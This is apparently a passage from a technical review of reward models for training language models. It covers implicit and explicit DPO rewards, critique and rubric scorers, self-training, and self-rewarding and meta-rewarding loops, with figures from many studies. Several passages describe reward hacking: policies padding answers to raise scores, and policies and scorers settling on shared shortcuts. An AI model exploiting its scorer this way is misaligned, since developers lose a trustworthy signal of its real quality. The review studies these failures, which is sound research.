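Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared how accurate explicit and implicit scorers are on unfamiliar data. They built both kinds from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each scorer on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The two kinds were equally good on familiar data, where the explicit scorer was ahead in 52% of the experiments, but it was ahead in over 90% on unfamiliar data. The implicit reward lost 3% in accuracy on average,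 and 7% at most.

The other datasets differed from the training data in both prompts and answers, so Lin and colleagues also tested changes to each separately. To change the prompts, they trained the scorers on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles that the same labellers had judged. To change the answers, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback but had newer models answer them and GPT-4 supply the preference labels. The explicit scorer was more accurate in both tests.

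They then used both scorers to train a policy on prompts outside the labelled data. The policy, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, started with a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The scorers ranked its answers to the new prompts, and DPO training continued on those rankings. After two rounds, the win rate was 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward. A DPO policy can therefore improve by labelling its own answers to new prompts, but in this experiment it gained only about a quarter as much as with a separate reward model.

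Razin and colleagues confirmed part of this result and disputed another part. They trained both kinds of scorer from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and distinguished between new wording and new subjects. For scorers trained on UltraFeedback, new wording meant paraphrases and translations of its answers, and new subjects meant mathematics and code. For scorers trained on mathematics, new wording meant mathematics problems from another benchmark, and new subjects meant chat and code.

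| Training data | Test | Explicit, % correct | Implicit, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | New subjects | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | New subjects | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward was worse with new wording, but as good or better on new subjects. This does not necessarily contradict Lin and colleagues, who tested only chat, instruction following and summarisation. Moving from Reddit posts to news changes the vocabulary but not the task, so their "prompt shift" may be closer to what Razin and colleagues call new wording.

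The implicit reward handles new wording poorly because it is a sum over tokens. The probabilities of all next tokens must add up to one, so making one token more likely makes the alternatives less likely. If a winning summary of the beach post begins "A man asks", training on it can lower the score of an equally good summary that begins "The poster wants". Razin and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by training both kinds of scorer to rank agreement with a statement above disagreement, using four fixed phrases for each. Both learned the fixed phrases perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward model was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time, far worse than chance.

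Razin and colleagues also found that an implicit reward can recognise correct answers that its policy cannot write. They trained scorers to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward recognised them with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, although the policy behind it could not produce a single correct one. They therefore reject the idea that implicit rewards are less accurate because a policy has to learn to write good answers before it can recognise them.

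This is possible because the implicit reward in the formula depends on how much an answer's probability has changed. An answer whose probability rises from one in a billion to ten in a billion earns a high score but still almost never appears. Swamy and colleagues' account, in which simple scorers are easier to learn than good policies, could still explain why the resulting policies differ. The result rules it out only as the reason implicit rewards rank answers less accurately.

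### Scorers that write a critique or apply a rubric

A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a verdict or a score. It usually reads both answers side by side, and its instructions can include explicit criteria. Writing an assessment for each judgment takes more compute than outputting only a number. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, generative reward models usually beat models that output only a number, built on the same language model, in some reasoning tasks, and they tend to improve as the underlying model's reasoning improves.

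The advantage does not extend to every task. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested scorers on 1,865 prompts, most of which required them to pick the one correct answer out of four. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, scored 89.8% on mathematics, compared with 77.6% for the best one-number reward model. Averaged over all six areas, the one-number model scored higher, at 84.1% to Gemini's 79.5%, despite having only 8 billion parameters.

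A scorer that writes a critique can still rely on surface features, and its verdict can be right when the critique is wrong. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and contains a bulleted list, while the other is cold and clinical. The scorer chooses the sympathetic answer, but its critique gives the list as the reason.

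Scorers commonly give flawed reasons for correct verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with human critiques, using HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences and the reasons for them. In most of the models tested, 20% to 30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, and in one small reward model the figure was 44%. In mathematics, correct answers hardly ever came with invalid reasoning. A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so a scorer can often be right by luck.

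Training a scorer only on whether its verdicts are correct also reinforces correct verdicts with unsound reasons. When Lai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded the model only if both the verdict and the reasons were right, accuracy reached 76.3% and the share with unsound reasons fell to 29.2%. Most of their reference critiques came from Gemini 3 Pro rather than people, so the method partly replaces human judgment with that of a stronger model.

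Wang and colleagues gave the model a bonus when its main points matched those in a human critique. Because human critiques are expensive, they also trained a second model to predict the bonus for comparisons that had only a preference label. In their tests, this worked about as well as having a human critique for every comparison.

A rubric divides the judgment into separate criteria, each worth a number of points. This makes the standard visible, but it can favor long answers again. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of GRPO training in which criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight. Longer answers to the same prompt met more of these criteria, presumably because they had more room to mention things. Length had no such link to the criteria that required something to be absent, but those carried too little weight to offset the others.

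### Why test accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually choose a scorer by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. Malik and colleagues found that how well accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicts a scorer's usefulness depends on how the scorer is used. In best-of-N selection, a policy writes several answers and the scorer picks one. Across 113 reward models, with 16 answers per prompt, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

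The results differed for PPO training, in which Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. These were built on a different base model from the policy's, or had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

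They did not establish why a shared origin matters. Fein and colleagues offer a possible reason. All five of their reward models scored text somewhat higher or lower when it resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 and were 0.2 to 0.4 for some of the language models.

Lai and colleagues found a sharper contrast between two critique-writing scorers, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each scorer to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B, while its performance collapsed with RRM-32B. The scorers' critiques had already differed before this training. On HelpSteer3, 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 59% of RRM-32B's.

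Across all the scorers they tried, the correlation between a scorer's accuracy and the quality of the trained policy was only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. It rose to 0.92 to 0.96 when a verdict counted as correct only if its reasons were sound. However, these correlations come from a handful of scorers, and the one that caused the collapse also had the worst critiques, so that scorer may account for much of the increase.

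A reward model's size can affect the trained policy in ways that its accuracy does not capture. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Higher accuracy on the original RewardBench did not reliably lead to a better policy on Arena-Hard.

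A theoretical reason for the mismatch is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some errors barely affect training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified policy that answers a single prompt. They find that an error usually does no harm if the wrong score is below the policy's average. In the beach post example, if the summary that scored −0.4 deserved 0.3, training would make it less likely with either score, because both are below the average of 0.8.

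A reward model's errors can even help training. If the policy already often writes a mediocre answer, that answer can keep gaining probability because it scores above average and comes up in nearly every sample. Better but rarer answers then take a very long time to catch up. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score prevents this, though the score would count as a mistake on a benchmark. The damaging errors are high scores for bad answers that the policy is likely to write, so which errors are damaging differs from one policy to the next.

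Shang and colleagues used this analysis to weight each error by its likely harm. The weighted accuracy usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but in some cases the correlation was still weak. One difficulty is that the policy changes during training. The analysis shows that errors on answers the starting policy almost never writes have little effect at first, but the initial rarity needed to guarantee that the effect stays small grows exponentially with training time.

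## Letting a scorer label its own training data

More labelled comparisons would correct some of a scorer's errors. Self-training tries to get a similar effect without people, by having the scorer label new pairs of answers itself. The method comes from ordinary classification, such as sorting images into categories, and for a reward model it works like this:

1. Train the scorer on a small set of labelled comparisons.
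2. Let it predict the winner of each unlabelled pair.
3. Keep only the confident predictions as pseudo-labels.
4. Train the scorer again on the labelled and pseudo-labelled pairs together.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new scorer.

Confidence is the probability that the scorer assigns to its own prediction. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* sets the threshold at 80%. A Bradley-Terry reward model reaches that level when the two answers' scores differ by about 1.4 points. In the beach example, the pair that scored 2.1 and 0.3 would stay in the training data (86%), and the pair that scored 1.2 and 0.3 would be dropped (71%).

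Training a scorer on its own predictions, called pseudo-labels, can help it get more out of the human labels and out of what its language model learned in pretraining. Suppose the human labels have taught it that a good summary mentions the date at the beach. When it labels new pairs on that basis, the summaries it prefers may also tend to say what advice the man wants. Retraining on those pairs can teach the scorer this second feature, which then helps it judge pairs where both summaries mention the date.

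### Confirmation bias

The known weakness of self-training is confirmation bias. When the scorer confidently mislabels an example, the wrong label enters its training data, and retraining makes the scorer more confident of the same mistake.

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured this in networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. The networks trained on all their own predictions (pseudo-labels), without a confidence filter, and became much more certain about the images they got wrong. The error rate was 11.4% with 4,000 labelled images and 52.4% with 500. Training on 500 labels alone, in a somewhat different set-up, gave 43.6%, so the pseudo-labels may have increased the error rate.

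Part of the problem was that pseudo-labels far outnumbered real ones. Each training step used 100 images, and with 500 labels in total, only about one of those images had a real label. Including at least 16 labelled images in every step cut the error to 35.1%. Blending pairs of images and their labels, which keeps a network's predictions from becoming overconfident, cut it to 32.1% on its own. Using both methods cut it to 13.7%.

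Most wrong pseudo-labels appear early in training, according to *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022). A strict confidence threshold is the obvious protection, but *Towards Self-Adaptive Pseudo-Label Filtering for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023) notes that a high fixed threshold excludes most of the unlabelled data at first, and that the model may then overfit its few labels.

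### What a filter removes from 1,000 pairs

If a scorer picks the right answer in 70% of unlabelled pairs, and in 85% of the half it is most confident about, its accuracy on the other half must be 55%, barely better than guessing.

Out of 1,000 pairs, the scorer labels 700 correctly and 300 wrongly. Keeping only the half it is most confident about leaves 425 correct labels and 75 wrong ones. This discards 275 correct labels but halves the error rate, from 30% to 15%. If the remaining errors have nothing in common, they do limited damage, because no simple rule predicts them and correct labels outnumber them by almost six to one. The retrained scorer can then be more accurate than the pseudo-labels it was trained on.

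Now suppose that some of the errors share a cause. In 100 of the 1,000 pairs, one answer is padded and the other is concise, and people prefer the concise one. The scorer favours length and gets 70 of these pairs wrong. Its confidence grows with the difference in length, so most of the 70 land in the confident half:

| | All 1,000 pairs | Confident 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 700 | 425 |
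| Scattered errors | 230 | 15 |
| Padding errors | 70 | 60 |

The filter has removed 215 of the 230 scattered errors but only 10 of the 70 padding errors. If the confident half contains 65 of the pairs with a padded answer, the padded answer is labelled as better in 60 of them, or 92%, compared with 70% before filtering. A reward model fitted only to these labels would give padding a bonus of about 2.5 points instead of 0.8. A higher threshold would not help, because it would keep the pairs with the largest differences in length. Overall accuracy could still rise in the next round, since the other 900 pairs have much cleaner labels.

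### Results with a fraction of the labels

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* reports results for three scorers. Gemma 2B started with a quarter of the labels in a mixture of eight preference datasets, and Llama 3 8B started with a sixteenth. PairRM, a small model that its developers had already trained to compare answers, got no further labels. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing scores 50%. "Chat Hard" is one of RewardBench's four categories.

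| Scorer | Measure | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | With all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Average | 52.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 2B | Chat Hard | 36.0 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 35.7 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Average | 68.8 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Chat Hard | 40.8 | 52.9 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| PairRM | Average | 58.0 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | – |
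| PairRM | Chat Hard | 53.3 | 43.2 | 38.4 | 43.0 | – |

Self-training closed 76% of the gap to full labelling for Gemma and 88% for Llama. Gemma stopped improving after the second round, and PairRM made nearly all its progress in the first. The researchers gave Llama so few labels because a quarter of the full set would have left it little room to improve. Self-training therefore made up for missing labels, but the experiment gives no evidence that it can produce a better scorer than full labelling does.

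The Chat Hard scores show that a systematic error can survive self-training. According to the researchers, the benchmark's ordinary chat category favours long answers and Chat Hard favours short ones. Gemma scored 50% on Chat Hard before any preference training, 36% after training on the labels it was given, and still 36% after three rounds of self-training, although its average had risen by ten points. Training on the full set of labels gave only 37.5%, so the bias came from the labels. PairRM also got worse on Chat Hard as its average improved. But Llama rose from 41% to 59%, so self-training can also weaken a bias. The researchers attribute this to the larger model's capacity.

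In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried to get past the plateau by changing which pairs they kept. Their reward models started with 15% of the labels and gave each answer a score between 0 and 1. At first they kept pairs with one answer above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. When too few of these were left, they switched to pairs of more similar quality whose scores still differed by more than 0.3, and when those ran out, they stopped training.

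Across four datasets and three language models, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on average and ended within 0.3 points of the same models trained on all the labels. Accuracy rose most in the first round, by 4.5 points, and least in the second, when Llama 2 13B got worse on UltraFeedback. More easy pairs had stopped helping by then, but switching to the harder pairs in the third round raised accuracy again.

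UltraFeedback's labels are synthetic, so some of the gain does not replace human judgment. Llama 3 8B scored 69.0% on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow with either 15% or all of the labels, and self-training raised its score to 70.8%. Since adding labels had not helped, the improvement probably came from the choice of pairs or from the extra training.

Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that accuracy never falls from one round to the next, assuming that the first scorer beats chance and that more than half of the confident labels are correct. These assumptions look too weak for the conclusion. The scorer with the padding bias satisfies them, and so do labels that are 60% correct, which could easily lower the accuracy of a scorer that is already 70% accurate.

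Lee and colleagues' semi-supervised preference optimisation used the smallest share of labels, 1%. They trained a policy on 611 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback and 20,786 single answers from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The threshold between good and bad answers is the score that would misclassify the fewest winners and losers among the labelled pairs, and it moves as training changes the scores. Training has no separate rounds. It starts with all the weight on the labelled pairs and gradually reduces that weight towards their share of the data, about 3%, so that pseudo-labels count for little while the scorer is weak.

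With Mistral 7B as the policy, the method's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.7%. The best alternative reached 18.2% with the same labels and 19.1% with ten times as many. But with Llama 3 8B, the method reached 14.8%, about the same as semi-supervised reward modelling (14.9%) and less than the best alternative with 10% of the labels (16.7%).

Some of the improvement may also come from imitating well-written single answers, which has little to do with the threshold. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about sewing on a button, which their policy answered with a list of materials and numbered steps, much like an UltraChat answer that had received a "good" pseudo-label.

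### Feeding a policy's own ranking back to it

Bootstrapping with DPO implicit rewards has no confidence threshold, though the best and worst answers it keeps are the furthest apart in score. In round $t$, before the deduction for length, the score is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{t-1}$ is the current policy and $\pi_{t-2}$ the one before it. An answer scores well if the latest update made it more likely. Whatever that update encouraged, for good reasons or bad, therefore gets another push.

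Length is the clearest case. When Chen and colleagues ranked answers by the raw implicit reward, the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. One round of training on those pairs raised the length-adjusted win rate of Zephyr 7B, one of their two base models, only from 12.7% to 13.3%. They then subtracted a length penalty from the reward, set so that winners and losers had nearly equal average lengths, and one round of training raised the win rate to 18.9%. Setting the penalty required no human labels, but they had to know in advance that length was the problem.

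A third round undid much of the progress. Zephyr fell from 20.7% to 14.0%, and the Llama 3 model from 27.6% to 20.6%, though both stayed above their starting points. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts contributed to the fall. Self-labelling is probably not the whole cause, because Zephyr also fell, from 13.4% to 5.0%, in a second pass of ordinary DPO on the original labels. Chen and colleagues mixed some of the original labels into each round to keep the policy from merely reinforcing its existing preferences. Llama 3 did best when these labels made up only a tenth of the data.

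The rankings were fairly good at the start. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data. This is the reverse of what Lin and colleagues found on unfamiliar data, perhaps because the policy here was ranking its own answers.

### Teaching the reward model that newer answers are better

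*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model without new labels to keep it accurate as the policy changes. After each policy update, the old and new policies answer the same prompts, and the new policy's answer counts as the winner, on the assumption that training has improved the policy. The reward model then trains on these pairs and some of its own earlier rankings.

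Unlike ordinary confidence filtering, this filter removes a pair only if the old reward model scores the old answer higher by more than one standard deviation of its scores. It keeps pairs where the disagreement is milder. In plain self-training, a pseudo-label always agrees with the scorer that produced it, but here some labels contradict the scorer, so training on them can change which answer it scores higher.

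The policy started from Llama 3 8B, with a length-adjusted win rate of 23.1% on AlpacaEval 2. This rose to 38.4% after one policy update and to 54.1% after a second, which used the updated reward model. Repeated DPO with a frozen reward model reached 47.2% after three updates on more data. When the reward model was updated only on its own rankings, the final policy scored 6.3 points lower, so the comparisons between old and new answers helped. The reward model's average on RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, almost entirely because of a nine-point gain in reasoning.

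The assumption that newer answers are better depends on the quality of the reward model that trained the policy. If the policy has raised its scores by padding, the newer answers will tend to be padded, and the reward model will learn to prefer padding. Shi and colleagues limit this by choosing the shortest of the above-average answers as the winner in policy training. Their stopping rule gives less protection. It ends training when the best new policy beats the previous one on fewer than 60% of prompts, but the same reward model picks the winners, so a policy that exploits its errors would pass. They warn that over-optimisation may occur if the iterations continue without limit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general danger that a policy and a scorer that adapt only to each other may settle on shared shortcuts.

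### The errors that a confidence filter keeps

A confidence filter removes mistakes the scorer makes with low confidence, mostly on close calls and unfamiliar cases where the evidence for either answer is weak. The filter keeps mistakes that come from a rule the scorer has learned too strongly, such as a preference for longer answers, because the rule produces high confidence along with the error. Training on those mistakes reinforces them.

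Checking whether a scorer repeats its verdicts also fails to catch consistent biases, such as always preferring the longer answer. *ConsistRM* (2026) builds pseudo-labels partly from how consistent a model's verdicts are over the course of training, which should remove verdicts that flip from one check to the next.

Other methods check the scorer against human labels. *PerSPL* (2026), which learns the preferences of individual users, adjusts its confidence estimates using only labelled comparisons. It also restarts the reward model from random weights before each round, so that old mistakes can return only through the pseudo-labels. The confidence adjustment corrects general overconfidence, but it may miss a bias that affects one pair in ten, because the confidence can be right on average and badly wrong for those pairs.

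*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses a second scorer, trained only on comparisons that people have verified. It keeps a pair from an unverified pool if the pair's existing label agrees with this scorer and with either a group of language-model judges or the current best reward model. About five million pairs passed. This check can catch a bias that only one scorer has, but not one that both learned from the same human labels. To find that kind of error, people would have to judge pairs on which the scorers confidently agree, and a developer trying to use fewer human labels has the least reason to show them those pairs.

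## The model as its own judge

A developer who wants to use fewer human labels can also drop the separate scorer. A language model that answers questions can usually grade answers when instructed to, so one model can write answers, grade them and train on its own grades. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They hoped the judge would improve along with the policy, whereas a frozen reward model keeps the errors it starts with.

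### Self-rewarding training step by step

Yuan and colleagues began with human data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. They trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 prompts with human-written answers. For some prompts, the collection also has several answers ranked by people, which the researchers turned into 1,630 examples of judging. The rankings had no scores or reasons, so a model trained on the 3,200 answers added them. The researchers kept its assessments only if the scores put the answers in the same order as people had.

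After training on both sets, the model enters a loop:

1. A language model writes new prompts in the style of the human ones. Yuan and colleagues used a fixed chat model for this.
2. The policy writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The policy grades each answer three times, and the average is the answer's score. The judging prompt offers up to five points, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and asks for a brief justification before the score.
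4. The best and worst answers become a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the updated policy starts the next round.

The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. People judged none of them, but training still relied on some outside judgment. Claude 2, another company's model, compared answers from successive checkpoints (saved copies of the policy), and its verdicts determined when each training run stopped.

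The wording of the judging prompt strongly affected how often the model's scores agreed with human rankings. Before the model had trained on any judging examples, its scores agreed on 65.1% of pairs when a five-point prompt told it to add up points, but on only 26.6% when another five-point prompt described each score as a level of quality.

### What improved, and who measured it

The table shows the model's results from its training on human answers alone to the end of the second round. The win rate is against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, not adjusted for length.

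| | Human answers only | With judging examples | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, % | – | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Average answer length, characters | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning, out of 10 | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Agreement with human rankings, % | 65.1 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |

The win rate doubled, but the model gained little in mathematics and logical reasoning. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems of GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

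GPT-4 graded most of these results, including the win rates and the scores out of 10. The answers more than doubled in length, so some of the improvement may reflect a preference for long answers shared by GPT-4 and the policy's own judge. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them. Like GPT-4, they judged answers from later rounds to be better, though people can favour long answers too.

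Most of the judge's improvement came before the loop began. The 1,630 examples based on human rankings raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-rewarding added 3.0. The test set had only 541 answers, so each round's gain amounts to roughly ten comparisons. People wrote all of these answers, but in the loop the judge ranks the policy's own answers, which were getting longer each round.

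### Why the signal weakens

One problem with a five-point scale is that a good policy earns four or five points for most answers, so many pairs end in a tie. *IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of scoring on RewardBench with eight small models. Llama 3 8B gave the better answer a higher score in only 32% of pairs, and Mistral 7B in 17%. Both did worse than guessing because ties counted as mistakes. *IPO* then asked each model whether an answer was suitable and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This raised accuracy to 69% for Llama and 78% for Mistral, so the models could tell the answers apart much better than their five-point scores suggested.

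A finer scale does not help if the answers become too similar. Training makes a policy's answers less varied, and its worst answers improve along with its best. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in Llama 3.1 8B over four rounds of self-rewarding, using GPT-4o mini to score the chosen and rejected answers. The gap in score between the two shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of them became more alike.

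The effect on training follows from the gradient of the DPO loss, which gives the direction and size of each update. For one pair it is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the difference in implicit reward between the two answers. The last bracket combines a push to make the winner more likely with a push to make the loser less likely. If the answers are nearly the same, the two pushes act on the model's parameters in nearly opposite ways and cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the bracket can be no larger than a constant times the distance between the two representations.

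The paper's figures show a slowdown in improvement, though it describes the result as a collapse of training. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.7% at the start to 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9% after each of the four rounds.

The judge may also fail to improve. DPO trains the policy on answers, not on judgments, so any gain in judging has to come as a side effect. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for this gain in Mistral 7B by comparing its written judgments with its implicit reward. Through three rounds, the two disagreed on about half of all pairs, the rate expected by chance.

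The judge and the policy's implicit reward disagreed almost as often on pairs from the previous round, which is more surprising. The policy had just trained on the labels for those pairs, so its implicit reward should largely reproduce them. The current judge was therefore contradicting labels from the previous round's judge. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the judge may have improved and was correcting old mistakes, but it did no better than guessing on RewardBench, so noise is the likelier explanation.

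With such a poor judge, self-rewarding achieved almost nothing. The length-adjusted win rate was 10.7% both before training and after three rounds. A version of Mistral that its developers had already trained to follow instructions also improved little, with its length-adjusted win rate rising only from 23.5% to 24.0%. Its ordinary win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but its answers nearly doubled in length.

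### Training the judging skill

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by some of the researchers behind the original method, adds judgments to the training data. The model takes a third role, as meta-judge, in which it compares two of its own judgments of the same answer.

In each round, the model writes seven answers per prompt and judges each one 11 times. The method uses the average scores to form the usual preference pairs of answers. To keep answers from getting longer, it chooses the shortest high-scoring answer as the winner and the longest low-scoring answer as the loser. For each prompt, it also picks the answer whose 11 scores varied most, and the meta-judge compares that answer's judgments two at a time, in both orders. The judgments with the best and worst records form a second kind of preference pair, and DPO trains the model on both kinds.

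Over four rounds of training with the meta-judge, the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5%, so the meta-judge accounts for only part of the gain. On Arena-Hard, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, each with a margin of error of about two points.

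The evidence that the model became a better judge is weaker still. On 170 pairs labelled by GPT-4, the judge agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time before any training, 57.4% after meta-rewarding and 53.0% after plain self-rewarding. When the judges instead picked the best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with the two trained judges about equally often (64.5% and 64.4%). Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last in later rounds.

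The meta-judge also became biased toward high scores. It preferred the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these preferences taught the judge to give higher scores, and its average score for answers written by the same untrained model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7. With most scores near the maximum, the judge had less room to separate good answers from mediocre ones. The meta-judge also increasingly preferred whichever judgment came first. These biases hindered further improvement, so the researchers trained the judging skill only in the first two of the four rounds.

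A meta-judge needs checking, as a judge does. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats it as an open question whether training a model's own verifier removes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

### Requiring two internal scorers to agree

Zhou and colleagues used the disagreement they had found to filter training pairs. The policy's written judge and its implicit reward both predict the winner of each pair, and DPO trains only on pairs where they agree. A second term in the loss trains the two scorers to agree by pulling one's prediction towards the other's when the other is at least 70% confident.

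Three rounds of training raised the length-adjusted win rate of Mistral 7B from 10.8% to 24.9%. The win rate reached only 14.2% with the implicit reward alone, and 15.9% with a separate reward model trained on outside preference data. For the instruction-trained Mistral, the method raised the win rate from 22.1% to 35.0%.

The method also averaged the judge's predictions over four versions of the judging prompt and subtracted points for length. The last round raised the win rate from 18.5% to 24.9%. When the researchers removed one component at a time from that round, the policy still reached 22.4% without the agreement filter and 22.7% without the training for agreement. Each of these two components helped a little, but no test removed both.

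On RewardBench, the labels were more accurate when the two scorers agreed than when either was used alone, which supports filtering by agreement. But both scorers are parts of the same model, and Zhou and colleagues had to correct both for favouring longer answers. Checking for agreement cannot reveal a bias that both scorers share, and training them to agree can spread one scorer's confident mistake to the other.

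### Pairs from earlier and later checkpoints

Wang and colleagues kept the judge as it was and made the answers in each pair more different. Their method, temporal self-rewarding, takes losing answers from the past and winning answers from a preview of the future:

1. The current policy and the original model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current policy scores all 14.
2. The current policy's best answer becomes the winner, and the worst of the 14 becomes the loser. The loser usually comes from the original model as the policy improves.
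3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model, which writes seven more answers.
4. If the current policy scores one of these above the existing winner, it becomes the new winner.
5. DPO trains the current policy on the revised pairs, and the temporary model has no further use.

Each round of this method needs two training runs, so the researchers compared two rounds of it with four of ordinary self-rewarding. Llama 3.1 8B reached a length-adjusted win rate of 27.9% with this method and 19.9% with ordinary self-rewarding. The rates were 34.0% and 21.5% for Qwen2.5 7B, and 38.7% and 35.6% for Llama 3.1 70B. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, hardly improved with either method.

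Most of the benefit came from using the original model's answers as losers, which gave 25.7% after four rounds without the temporary model. This change is easy to make because the original model is always available, but it does not correct the judge. If the judge rewards padding, using old, concise answers as losers would still train the model to pad.

Both ordinary and temporal self-rewarding also improved when Wang and colleagues replaced the policy's judgments with those of a better judge, a separate 13-billion-parameter model. A 6-billion-parameter judge did about as well as the policy itself.

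### Preferences from how an answer was produced

The remedies so far all rely on the model's evaluation of its own answers. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, August 2026) instead labels an answer as better because of how it was produced. A challenger model writes prompts, a solver model answers them, and a judge, which is a separate reward model, scores the answers. The solver is trained to raise its scores, while the challenger gets a higher reward when the solver scores badly and a penalty for repeating itself.

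The judge then trains on two kinds of pairs, in equal numbers:

- **Solver against challenger.** Both answer the same prompt, and the solver's answer counts as the winner, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
- **Divided against direct.** The challenger splits a task into three to five smaller ones, the solver answers each, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's direct answer to the whole task.

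For example, a request for a week's family itinerary in Paris can be split into smaller tasks covering transport, hotels, activities, restaurants and layout. The combined answer may include details that a single attempt leaves out, so it can give the judge an example of a better answer than the solver usually produces.

Chu and colleagues tested the method on two Qwen3 models that had been pretrained but not trained as assistants. They averaged results over 11 benchmarks with checkable answers and, separately, over three open-ended benchmarks graded by other language models. The frozen version of the method never updates the judge.

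| Solver | Benchmarks | Before | Frozen judge | J-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Checkable | 44.9 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | Open-ended | 9.6 | 16.4 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | Checkable | 50.7 | – | 58.6 |
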